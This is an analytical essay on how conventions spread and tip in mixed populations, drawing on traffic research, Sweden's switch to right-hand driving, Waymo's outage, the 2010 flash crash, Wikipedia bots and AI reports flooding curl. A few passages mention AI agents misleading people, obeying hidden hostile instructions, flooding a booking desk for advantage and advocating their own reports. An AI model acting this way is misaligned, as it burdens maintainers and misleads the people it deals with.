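*Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) derives the same rule for the spread of new technologies and habits. The tipping point is 50% if the two conventions are equally good, 25% if the new one is three times as good, and 75% if the new one is only a third as good. Even a worse convention can therefore take over if enough newcomers stick to it.

On the road, a mismatch can do far more harm than a lost opportunity. If each party loses *m* in a mismatch, the same reasoning gives a tipping point of (*a* + *m*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + 2*m*). The table uses *a* = 1.

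| Value of the new convention (*b*) | Mismatch costs nothing | Mismatch costs 1 | Mismatch costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 46% |
| 9 | 10% | 17% | 37% |

When a mismatch is very harmful, the tipping point approaches 50% however good the new convention is, because avoiding a clash matters more than the convention's benefits. A better way of merging could therefore spread from a fairly small share of drivers, but switching to a better side of the road would need nearly half of them.

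### The share that a person meets

The *s* in the formula is the share among those a person meets, which can differ greatly from the share in the whole population. If automated cars made up 2% of a country's traffic but 40% of the traffic in one city centre, drivers there could have good reason to change their habits even if drivers elsewhere had none.

Easley and Kleinberg show how this can stop a convention from spreading. In one of their examples, 17 people are linked in a network. The old behaviour has a payoff of 2 and the new one has a payoff of 3, so each person switches once 40% of their contacts have. Two people start using the new behaviour, which spreads to five more and then stops. The other ten belong to two groups whose members each have at least two-thirds of their contacts inside their own group. The first member to switch would need 40% of their contacts to have switched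 already, but at most a third of those contacts are outside the group. If the new behaviour's payoff rises to 4, the threshold falls to a third and everyone switches.

Easley and Kleinberg prove that, in this model, only such groups can stop the spread. Traffic mixes people more than friendship does, but it still has local clusters, and driverless taxis operate in particular cities. Two conventions could therefore coexist for a long time, and drivers who travel between areas with different conventions would be most at risk of a mismatch.

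### A committed minority among people

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a minority could overturn a convention. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired people at random and showed them a photograph of a face, the same one every time. Each person typed a name for it. Partners earned 10 cents each if they typed the same name and lost 10 cents each if they didn't. Participants saw only their partner's choice and did not know the size of their group.

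Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers' confederates then all began using a different name and never gave it up. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31%, most participants adopted it, including between 72% and 100% in groups with 25 to 27%. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, which had just one more confederate.

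The two names were equally good, so the formula gives a tipping point of 50%. The lower figure is explained by how people judge what others are doing. The *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) describe a model in which people use whichever name they have seen most often in their last dozen or so encounters. This rule correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices.

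If a quarter of a person's partners are confederates, then by chance more than half of their last 12 partners will have been confederates about 1.4% of the time. At a share of 20%, this happens about 0.4% of the time. When it does happen, the person starts using the new name, so others see it more often, and the confederates never switch back. The 50% threshold still applies to each person's recent interactions, but a committed quarter of the group is enough to make people cross it.

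Longer memories average out these chance runs. In the model, people who remember 100 encounters change only when the minority reaches 40%. A minority smaller than 10% can be enough if the new name brings twice the reward of the old one.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. Their participants had no attachment to the old name and little to lose from a mismatch. Drivers have practised their customs for years, and a mismatch can injure them, so overturning a road custom would probably take a larger minority.

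Software does resemble the confederates in one respect, because a convention fixed in a car's program stays the same whatever the car meets on the road, until the company issues an update. A fleet with its own convention would therefore be a committed minority, even if nobody intended it. But a fleet that follows human custom would be just as committed to the old convention and would make it harder to overturn. Tipping therefore depends on the share of cars with a different convention, which may be much smaller than the share of cars driven by machines.

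### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a similar game played by language models instead of people. Most groups had 24 agents, all copies of the same model. In each round two agents independently picked a letter from a list, and each gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt contained the rules and the results of its last five rounds, with no mention of a wider group.

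Every group settled on one letter when given ten to choose from, and groups running three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds. Groups favored some letters over others even when individual agents had no preference at the start. When the choice was between Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time in their first round, but all 40 groups of these agents settled on M.

The preference appeared only after agents had played a few rounds. An agent that had played M and then Q, with a mismatch both times, chose M next 85% of the time. After Q and then M, again with two mismatches, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A company could therefore test a single agent once, find it neutral, and still release a population that reliably drifts towards one convention.

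Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the other letter, and looked for the smallest number that could change the group's convention.

| Model | Committed share that overturned M | Committed share that overturned Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (70B) | 12.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 67% | 46% |

The 0% means that groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without outside pressure. The Llama 3 figures are not strictly comparable with the rest, because those groups had 48 agents with memories of three rounds.

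Critics suggested that the models might be repeating what they had learned from published accounts of such games. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the collective bias and the tipping points, which go beyond agreement between agents. This answer is reasonable, because familiarity with the game could help agents converge but would hardly explain why they preferred M to Q. Groups also developed biases when random strings of characters replaced the letters.

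The larger problem is that the results may not apply elsewhere. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones, the choices had no meaning, and every group contained only copies of a single model, with no people. The experiment does not establish a general tipping point for AI agents, and the spread from 0% to 67% is a reason to doubt that one exists. Averaging these results with those of Centola and colleagues would not give a reliable figure for a mixed group either, because people and models might respond differently to one another than to their own kind.

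### A second code for machines

In the tipping formula, everyone must choose one convention. Easley and Kleinberg also consider people who learn both, like residents of a border region who speak French and German. Being bilingual lets them deal with everybody, but it takes time and effort, which the model represents as *c*. This option hardly works on the road, because a driver cannot keep left for some oncoming cars and right for others, or tell from a distance which convention each driver has learned.

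Machines can identify one another by radio and change their behaviour from one encounter to the next. A car could keep to human custom with people and use a faster code with other equipped cars. If a share *s* of the cars it meets have the same code, the car gains *s*(*b* − *a*) on average, so the second code is worthwhile when

*s* > *c* ÷ (*b* − *a*)

With *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and *c* = 0.1, this share is 5%, compared with 25% for a car that has to give up the old convention. Machines could therefore develop their own code long before any tipping point and without requiring people to change. The code would be of little use at first, because equipped cars would seldom meet.

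By the same arithmetic, keeping the human custom adds (1 − *s*)*a* to the payoff of a car that already has the machine code. If maintaining the custom also lowers the payoff by 0.1, a designer who considers only these payoffs would drop it once more than 90% of encounters were with machines. Easley and Kleinberg describe a similar sequence along a line of people who start with the old behaviour. When the new behaviour is much better, each person first becomes bilingual and then, two steps later, abandons the old behaviour, because all their neighbours can now use the new one. On the road, the remaining people could not use the machine code, so they would lose the custom they depend on.

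Two codes can also cause trouble earlier, because people learn customs partly by watching. The simulated cars in Tartu reliably avoided one another, but in most encounters the car on the main road gave way. If real cars used such a code only among themselves, they wouldn't misread one another, but a learner driver watching them would pick up the wrong rule, and so might a pedestrian trying to guess which car would move next.

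### Junctions where cars reserve space

The most developed example of a traffic code for machines is a junction where cars book their crossing in advance. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) starts its argument for this design with the slack that engineers build into roads to allow for human limits. Traffic lights leave a pause between one green and the next so that slow drivers can clear the junction, and a car waits at a red light at night even when nobody else is there. Once most cars can measure distance and time precisely, much of this slack is unnecessary.

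Dresner and Stone's system replaces the lights with a computer at each junction. It works as follows:

1. An approaching car sends a request with its expected arrival time, speed, size and ability to brake and accelerate.
2. The computer divides the junction into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path across them.
3. If no other car has reserved any of those tiles for the same moments, the computer reserves them and confirms the request.
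4. Otherwise it rejects the request, and the car slows down and tries again.

No car may enter the junction without a reservation. Requests are handled in the order they arrive, and cars from different manufacturers need to share only the message format. In simulation, cars crossed with almost no delay, and the junction could handle several times as much traffic as one with ordinary lights before queues grew without limit.

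In the basic version, the lights would stay red permanently, so human drivers could never cross. *Sharing the Road* (Dresner and Stone, 2007) therefore adds working traffic lights. A green light reserves every tile that a car in that lane might use, and automated cars may cross on red if the tiles they need are free.

In Dresner and Stone's simulations of a junction with three lanes from each direction, most of the reduction in delay came only after nine in ten cars were automated. They tested two patterns of traffic lights. In the first, all the lanes from one direction turn green together. This suits traffic with many human drivers, and average delay fell a little as their share dropped from 100% to 10%. In the second, only one lane at a time turns green, which leaves more of the junction free for reservations but works badly when most drivers are human. Delay fell sharply when they switched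 to this pattern once fewer than 10% of drivers were human.

That average can obscure a disadvantage for the remaining human drivers. If each green phase lasts equally long, a lane is green a quarter of the time under the first pattern and a twelfth of the time under the second. Human drivers would face a red light for much more of the cycle while automated cars crossed in front of them.

People would also lose information they now get from watching other traffic. At an ordinary junction, a driver can infer from crossing traffic which direction has priority, and can guess that the light has changed when cars in the next lane set off. Where cars reserve their paths through the junction, a car crossing on red has permission for one path at one moment, and its movement doesn't show whether anyone else can go. A gap that looks safe to a pedestrian may already be reserved for a car about to arrive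 at full speed.

These results come from a simulator with a single junction and human drivers who obey the lights. The *Technical Report* (2022) on a later simulator for mixed junctions argues that much of the research since then has ignored human-driven cars or used simulations too simple to show much about real roads. The late gain is still plausible, because it follows from how much space a green light has to keep clear for human drivers, even when there are few of them.

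### When a whole fleet needs help at once

No city has enough automated cars to test such a junction, but San Francisco has enough to show another effect of having many of them. A power cut there on 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and Waymo's cars stopped across the city, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

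Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. The slow replies added to congestion.

A rough calculation shows why a system that copes well on ordinary days can fail like this. If 1,000 cars each need help 1% of the time, independently of one another, about ten will need it at any moment, and a team of 25 people will almost never be fully occupied. If a power cut makes a fifth of the cars request help at once, the same team has 200 requests. At a minute each, the last car waits eight minutes, and by then other cars will have requested help again. Human drivers at the same dark junctions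 didn't share this bottleneck, because each could decide alone.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, calling the event an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is useful because each car could follow its design correctly and the fleet could still block the streets. But the design depended on requests being rare. Waymo's figures don't include how many cars got stuck or for how long. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disabled mobile networks, so lost connections may have caused some of the stoppages.

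A small fleet with a proportionately small support team could have the same backlog, but ten stranded cars would not block a city. In a large fleet, stranded cars can also block one another, as Stanford CIS, a Stanford University centre for law and technology, noted of some of the driverless taxis. Staff may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the people helping it treat each car as a separate case. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen cars could obstruct roads after an earthquake or during a fire.

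Waymo had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was updating the whole fleet to give cars more information about regional power cuts. Because the cars share software, one weakness can affect them all, but a repair can also reach them all quickly. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that governments need to regulate how companies use remote assistance. A regulator could require a company to show that its support team can cope when a large part of the fleet needs help at the same time.

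### How Sweden changed sides

A convention can change all at once, without gradually reaching a tipping point. In 1967, Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right in a single night.

Sweden had good reasons to switch to driving on the right. Norway and Finland drove on the right, so the 5 million vehicles that crossed their borders with Sweden each year had to change sides. More than 90% of Swedish drivers had cars with the steering wheel on the left, which gave them a poor view when overtaking. But no driver could start the change alone, because driving on the right while everyone else kept left would lead to a head-on collision. The change was also unpopular. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to stay on the left, but parliament decided on the switch anyway in 1963.

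The government set up a commission to prepare the public through a long education programme and advertising, including on milk cartons and underwear. Workers moved or replaced about 350,000 signs. They installed a second set of traffic signals at junctions, covered in black plastic, and painted new road markings, hidden under black tape. Bus operators bought more than 1,000 new buses with doors on the right and converted about 8,000 old ones.

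On Sunday 3 September, the authorities banned non-essential traffic from 1 a.m. to 6 a.m., and for much longer in Stockholm and Malmö. Any vehicle still on the road had to stop at 4:50, cross carefully to the other side and stop again. At 5:00 it could set off on the right.

Sweden recorded 157 minor accidents that day, 32 of which caused injuries. The next day there were 125 traffic accidents, compared with 130 to 198 on earlier Mondays. Motor insurance claims fell by 40% but returned to normal within six weeks, and by 1969 accident rates were back to their earlier level. The usual explanation is that people thought the roads had become more dangerous than they were and drove very carefully until the feeling wore off. The early figures therefore reflected people's caution more than any benefit of driving on the right.

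### What would a managed switch look like with machines?

With automated cars, some parts of the change that took Sweden four years would be harder than others. A company can give its whole fleet a new convention overnight, but people would still need education, clear signs and time to practise. Because updating the software is so easy, it is tempting to skip the rest, and the company needs no referendum or act of parliament unless the law requires one.

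Swedish drivers could also keep right as easily as they had kept left, but a person cannot reserve tiles in a junction by radio or follow another car at a gap that depends on instant braking signals. A switch like Sweden's therefore suits only conventions that people can use too, such as a standard light that means "I am giving way to you" or a stricter rule about who goes first at a four-way stop. The closest equivalent for codes that only machines can use is to set aside certain lanes, junctions or hours for those codes and keep human custom everywhere else.

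In Sweden, one authority switched the side of the road for all drivers on one date. If several companies each updated their cars on their own schedule, people could face three or four conventions on the same street. A regulator could prevent this by setting a common date and publishing the new convention well in advance. It could also try the convention in one district first, which Sweden could not sensibly do when it changed sides. If the trial went badly, the companies could restore the old software the same day, though people who had learned the new habit would take longer to lose it.

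The Swedish accident figures suggest that such a trial should continue after people stop paying attention to the change, since the useful measurements would begin then. A regulator who stopped counting after a month would have credited Sweden's new rule with an improvement that soon disappeared. People are also likely to be careful at first around any well-publicised change in how machines behave.

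Some participants cannot make the switch. Sweden's trams ran on fixed tracks, often with doors on only one side, so Helsingborg replaced its trams with buses and Malmö did the same on most of its network. Pedestrians, cyclists and owners of older cars would be in a similar position if a city rebuilt its junctions around reservations, and the city could not replace them so easily. Dresner and Stone's mixed junction keeps crossing signals and traffic lights for them, which makes the machines somewhat slower than they could otherwise be.

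## What happens when AI agents enter other human institutions?

Other institutions mixed people and machines well before driverless taxis. Software has traded in financial markets for decades, and bots have edited Wikipedia since its early years. *A New Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Tsvetkova et al., 2024) reviews such cases and argues that studying only the people or only the machines in a mixed group isn't enough to predict what the group will do. Most of the older machines followed fixed rules, while today's AI agents write text and choose their next steps. The older cases are therefore better evidence about mixed groups in general than about how modern agents behave.

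### The flash crash of 2010

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined trading in the E-mini over four days in May 2010. The E-mini is a futures contract, traded only electronically, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. More than 15,000 accounts traded it during those days. On the first three days, an average of 15 high-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells at great speed, accounted for 34% of the volume. They made up about 0.1% of the accounts, so the machine share of a market depends heavily on whether it is measured by accounts or by volume.

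On the fourth day, 6 May, the market collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The official report gives this sequence, which Kirilenko and colleagues quote and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes in more detail:

1. Fears of a European debt default had made investors nervous. By early afternoon, waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from $6 billion to about $2.65 billion.
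2. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company's software began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, and the price fell by about 3%.
4. Trading volume rose, so the fund's software sold faster.
5. For about 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth. They traded more than 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. Waiting orders to buy fell to $58 million.
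6. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover.

The fund's software used heavy trading as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. Because 27,000 contracts were traded in those 15 seconds, its rule called for selling about 2,400 more in the next minute, although the high-frequency traders had absorbed only 200.

The crash also resembles what happens when a flow-smoothing car leaves too small a gap and has to brake once the gap is used up. High-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total on any of the four days, and the fund wanted to sell 75,000. Once the traders had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they began selling too.

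Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the three days before. Testing one of these traders' programs on an ordinary day would probably have revealed nothing wrong. The finding doesn't establish what caused the crash, because prices and holdings affect each other. The 2014 version of *The Flash Crash* went further and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

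The fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, disputed its role, pointing out in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that its sale was only about 1% of the day's volume. But a full day's volume is a poor measure of the pressure a sale creates over a few minutes when buyers are scarce. Within the previous year, the company had taken five hours to complete a sale of similar size, partly by hand. Another suspected contributor was Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with manipulating the E-mini market by placing large orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Such orders mislead any person or program that treats waiting orders as a sign of demand.

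### Circuit breakers

In individual shares, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Some firms that had a duty to keep offering prices had met it with offers so extreme that they never expected anyone to accept them. This followed the written rule but defeated its purpose. When the other offers disappeared, incoming orders traded at those extreme prices. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

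Regulators responded with more automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price had moved 10% in the previous five. A single mistaken trade could set off a pause, so the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a replacement. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that the newer rule blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The crash had not reached any of the thresholds for halting the whole market, which were falls of 10, 20 and 30%. The SEC also lowered these to 7, 13 and 20%.

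The main evidence for pauses from 6 May is that prices recovered after one five-second stop, though they might have recovered anyway. The stop could plausibly have helped, because traders could enter and cancel orders during it but not trade, which gave buyers time to return. City traffic has no equivalent, because cars that all stop at once block the road, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco power cut. Markets can have a similar problem if each trading program stops on its own. Many firms' systems shut themselves down that day, and the official report warns that a market can run out of buyers when many participants withdraw at the same time.

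### When both sides of a deal use software

Pricing software offers a test of how the share of automated sellers in a market affects customers. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both adopted it. Gains in motorway capacity also depend on pairs of equipped cars, but those gains help other road users, while higher petrol margins cost drivers money. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing, so they may have misclassified some.

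AI agents can now both set prices and shop. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by researchers at Microsoft, in which some agents represented customers and others competing businesses. The best models came close to the best possible deals when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model tested also favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Businesses in such a market would have good reason to compete on speed, as high-frequency traders do. The experiment included no human buyers or sellers, and newer models may compare offers more carefully.

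### How Wikipedia approves bots

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, but its bot policy requires a bot to be harmless and useful, have approval, use its own account and have a responsible operator. A committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, checks proposals for technical quality and usually asks for a trial run before approving a bot. The policy also covers scripts that only help a person edit faster.

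On Wikipedia, a bot's separate account shows other editors which changes a machine made and lets an administrator block the bot without blocking its owner. Wikipedia therefore chose to make its machines recognisable, but whether automated cars should be recognisable is still an open question.

Wikipedia also limits bots to tasks that editors already agree on. Without this rule, a bot could settle a dispute about style by changing 100,000 articles overnight, and new editors would then assume its version was the custom. But editors can disagree about whether a task is controversial. In a 2011 discussion in *Bot policy/Archive 25*, one editor considered an automated change mere formatting. Another replied that its meaning depended on context, and gave the example of a lone capital alpha, which looks just like the Latin letter A.

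Approving bots one at a time does not guarantee that they will work well together. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova et al., 2017) reported that over ten years, each bot on the English Wikipedia undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times, while each person undid other people's edits an average of three times. Bots make far more edits than people, so the gap is weak evidence of how prone they are to conflict. Geiger and Halfaker re-examined the data later that year and found that most of the bot reversals were routine maintenance, such as one bot updating a link that another had created.

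### Bots that help people coordinate

A controlled car smooths traffic by driving more steadily than the cars around it. *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes an experiment in which bots helped people coordinate by behaving slightly erratically.

The researchers recruited 4,000 people and placed them in 230 networks with 20 positions each. Everyone had to choose one of three colours, and the group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Players could see only their neighbours' choices and had five minutes. Thirty networks contained only people, and in the rest, bots took three of the 20 positions.

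Groups get stuck in this game because a player may have no good move. Someone whose three neighbours are green, orange and purple will clash with one of them whatever they choose, so they keep their colour. The clash can end only if a neighbour changes colour, and a neighbour with no clash of their own has no reason to. A bot that occasionally picks a colour at random can break the deadlock, even though its move looks like a mistake.

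Bots that occupied central positions and chose at random 10% of the time helped most, cutting the median time to a solution from 232 to 103 seconds. This was the best of nine combinations of randomness and position, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller effect. Errors also did almost no harm in the game, whereas a car that ignored the traffic one time in ten would cause crashes.

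In a later study, *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), the same two researchers used bots to intervene in people's choice of partners. They had 1,024 people in 64 groups play a game in which each player could contribute to a common benefit or keep the money. Cooperation usually declines in such games, but with the bots it rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. In both experiments, the researchers knew exactly what outcome would be good for the group, which is seldom so clear in an office or a market.

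In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested a more realistic task, in which more than 2,000 people made advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. People working with an agent produced more per person and sent fewer social messages, but pairs of people made better images. The study suggests that people drop some of the courtesies of teamwork when a partner doesn't need them, though it can't show whether they also drop them with human colleagues.

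### Too many reports of security flaws

Programmers who find a security flaw usually report it privately so the software's maintainers can fix it before attackers hear about it. This convention works only if maintainers have time to read the reports.

*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how security reports were handled at curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data over the internet. A team of seven received three or four reports a week and usually sent a first reply within an hour. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in a newsletter of 24 October 2026 that about ten were arriving each day, some 20 times as many. If each report took three hours of work in total, each member of a team of seven would have to spend more than four hours a day on them, weekends included.

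The team cannot ignore the flood of reports, because some of them are right. In his newsletter of 16 October 2026, Stenberg counts 24 vulnerabilities published alongside a single release. AI has become much better at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

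Fixes have not kept pace with the discovery of security flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses the company's strongest models to find such flaws. Of its 37,966 findings, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

These figures make the shortfall look somewhat worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, including some whose reports they never answered. Depending on the count, maintainers have fixed about 4% or 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports are also recent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the source of Poireault's figures, shows that the ledger gained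 more than 60% of its entries in the eight weeks after 8 September, but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Human checking is the bottleneck both at Anthropic and at the software projects that receive its reports. Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October, but its reviewers had checked only about 6,000. It then launched a service that sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them. This gets warnings out sooner but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle. Of the first 34 Anthropic reports that curl made public, its maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine.

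### How open-source projects have responded

In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would give up part of the private-reporting convention. Since 26 October, people have had to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, and only more serious ones stay private. Over 90% of earlier submissions had been below the "high" level. Attackers can read the public reports, but outsiders can now help assess and repair the flaws. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg (2026) explains that maintainers tag each new report for assessment and that anyone may comment before the maintainers decide.

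The change took effect six days after the announcement, while Sweden needed four years to switch sides of the road. One project can move quickly because it controls its own reporting page and can easily reverse a mistake. But a researcher who reports flaws to many projects now has to know which ones follow the old convention.

curl also limits each contributor to two open pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. Stenberg had seen a steep rise in AI-assisted proposals, some from people who did not seem to understand what their agent had written. The limit applies to everyone, whether or not they use AI. Wikipedia can impose rules on bots alone because bots have their own accounts, but an AI-written change usually arrives under a person's name. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also asks people to explain problems briefly in their own "human voice" instead of pasting long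 AI-generated text.

Other projects have set different rules. Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Fedora, another version, decided in 2025 to accept them if a person takes responsibility for the work and discloses substantial help from AI.

### When AI writes most of the code

In October 2026, Infobae reported from Anthropic's securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer's daily output of code was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

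Even if engineers write only a tenth of the code, they could in theory be typing more than in 2024, because a tenth of 45 times the output is still 4.5 times the 2024 total. The growth in output is more revealing, because nobody can read 45 times as much code with the same care. Engineers must be reading more selectively, relying on automated checks or leaving some of the review to other AI systems. The amount of code is also a poor measure of useful work, and these are the company's own figures.

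Anthropic could make this change quickly because it employs the engineers, owns the code and supplies the AI. Programmers follow many conventions to help human readers, such as keeping each change small and choosing clear names. If most future readers are machines, these habits may lose part of their purpose, as human driving customs would on a road with few human drivers. The filing's figures do not show whether this has begun.

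### Where the traffic comparison breaks down

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Traffic research is mostly about miscoordination, in which the parties want compatible things but fail to fit their actions together. Two drivers at a narrow gap disagree about who should go first, but neither wants a crash. A buyer and a seller are in conflict because they want different prices, and better coordination won't change that. The German petrol stations illustrate the third kind of failure, in which machines avoid competing with each other and customers pay more.

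Traffic is also unusually easy to measure. Researchers in Nashville could follow a wave from car to car and check whether it shrank. There is no comparable measure for a negotiation or a code review, and even a simple count of repaired flaws was 217 or 629, depending on the definition. It would be hard to calculate an agent's "gain" or to know whether a few well-behaved agents had any calming effect.

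Someone also has to be able to remove a machine that causes trouble. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Waymo's cars off the state's freeways with one order. Wikipedia can likewise block a bot, and an exchange can halt trading. No one has that authority across all open-source software. The curl project can turn an agent away, but the agent's owner can send it to thousands of other projects.

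A driverless car can communicate through little more than its speed, position and lights, while an AI agent can ask which convention applies or explain what it is about to do. This should prevent many misunderstandings of the kind that occur at junctions. But an agent that uses language can also mislead people, follow a hostile instruction hidden in a message, or send a maintainer more plausible text than they can review.

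The number of AI agents can also grow much faster than the number of driverless cars. Each car costs thousands of dollars and takes up road space, so cities have had years to get used to driverless taxis. Running another copy of an agent takes only computing power. The twentyfold rise in reports to curl took 13 months, and one person can now send as many messages as a whole department. The number of people using agents is therefore a poor guide to how often others will encounter them.

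Agents also work for rival employers or customers. Waymo's passengers want different destinations, but the company can give all its cars the same policy on yielding. By contrast, two agents built on the same model may have orders to outbid each other. Their shared training could still lead them to make the same mistake, so agents competing in a market could all fail in the same way, as cars in a single fleet could.

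Finally, unlike cars, agents can help shape the rules they operate under. They can draft policies, edit the documents that newcomers learn from and comment when a community debates its rules. When curl opened its assessments to everyone, it gained outside help, but it also allowed one person's agents to file a report and then argue in the comments that it is serious.

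## How should AI agents behave as a minority, and what should make that change?

While AI agents are few, they mostly deal with people who expect human habits. Agents could follow those habits, use the freedom custom allows to make things run better for everyone, keep strictly to written rules, or deal with institutions through separate channels. Each option has good arguments for it, and a small invented case helps to compare them.

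### A booking desk with 100 clients

Suppose an office takes bookings for 100 clients, and by custom each client sends one request. Nobody wrote this rule down, because sending ten requests for a better chance at the best slot was too much effort for a person. An AI agent can send ten in seconds. If the staff fill the best slot by drawing a request at random, the odds are as follows.

| Clients whose agents send ten requests | Total requests | Chance of the best slot for each of them | Chance for each other client |
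|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 1% |
| 1 | 109 | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 190 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 550 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1% | – |

The first agent would add only 9% to the staff's work, so they would hardly notice it. With fifty such agents, the staff would receive 550 requests. If all 100 clients used one, each would again have a 1% chance, but the staff would have ten times the work. Even then, no client would gain by stopping alone, because a client who returned to a single request would have about a tenth of the others' chance.

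Designers should judge conduct that is harmless from one agent as if every agent did it. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) describes this reasoning, called universalization, as asking "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" If things would go badly, anyone who does it is claiming a privilege they could not grant to everyone. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) applies a similar test to an ambulance crew who use the siren on routine trips. The plan would fail the test if most drivers ignored sirens once all crews did this. Whether drivers would ignore them is a factual question that researchers can investigate.

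Kant's version is narrower. As *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) explains, it depends only on whether we can imagine, without contradiction, a world in which everyone acts this way, not on whether we would like that world. On one reading, an action fails if it would no longer achieve its purpose in that world. Sending ten requests fails on this reading too, because the advantage disappears once everybody does it.

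The test is less hypothetical for software than for people. If one copy of a popular model concludes that ten requests are better than one, copies working for other clients will probably reach the same conclusion at about the same time.

### Conforming to custom

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues make the best case for conformity in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that societies hold together without shared goals because people share a sense of what is appropriate, which prevents or settles many conflicts. Only people acting together can change what is appropriate among strangers, so an agent that ignores a custom alone will cause friction without changing the custom.

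Many norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, are also impossible to state precisely. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI systems learn them as people do, from others' approval and disapproval. An agent that had learned the booking desk's custom this way would send one request, even if nobody had told it why.

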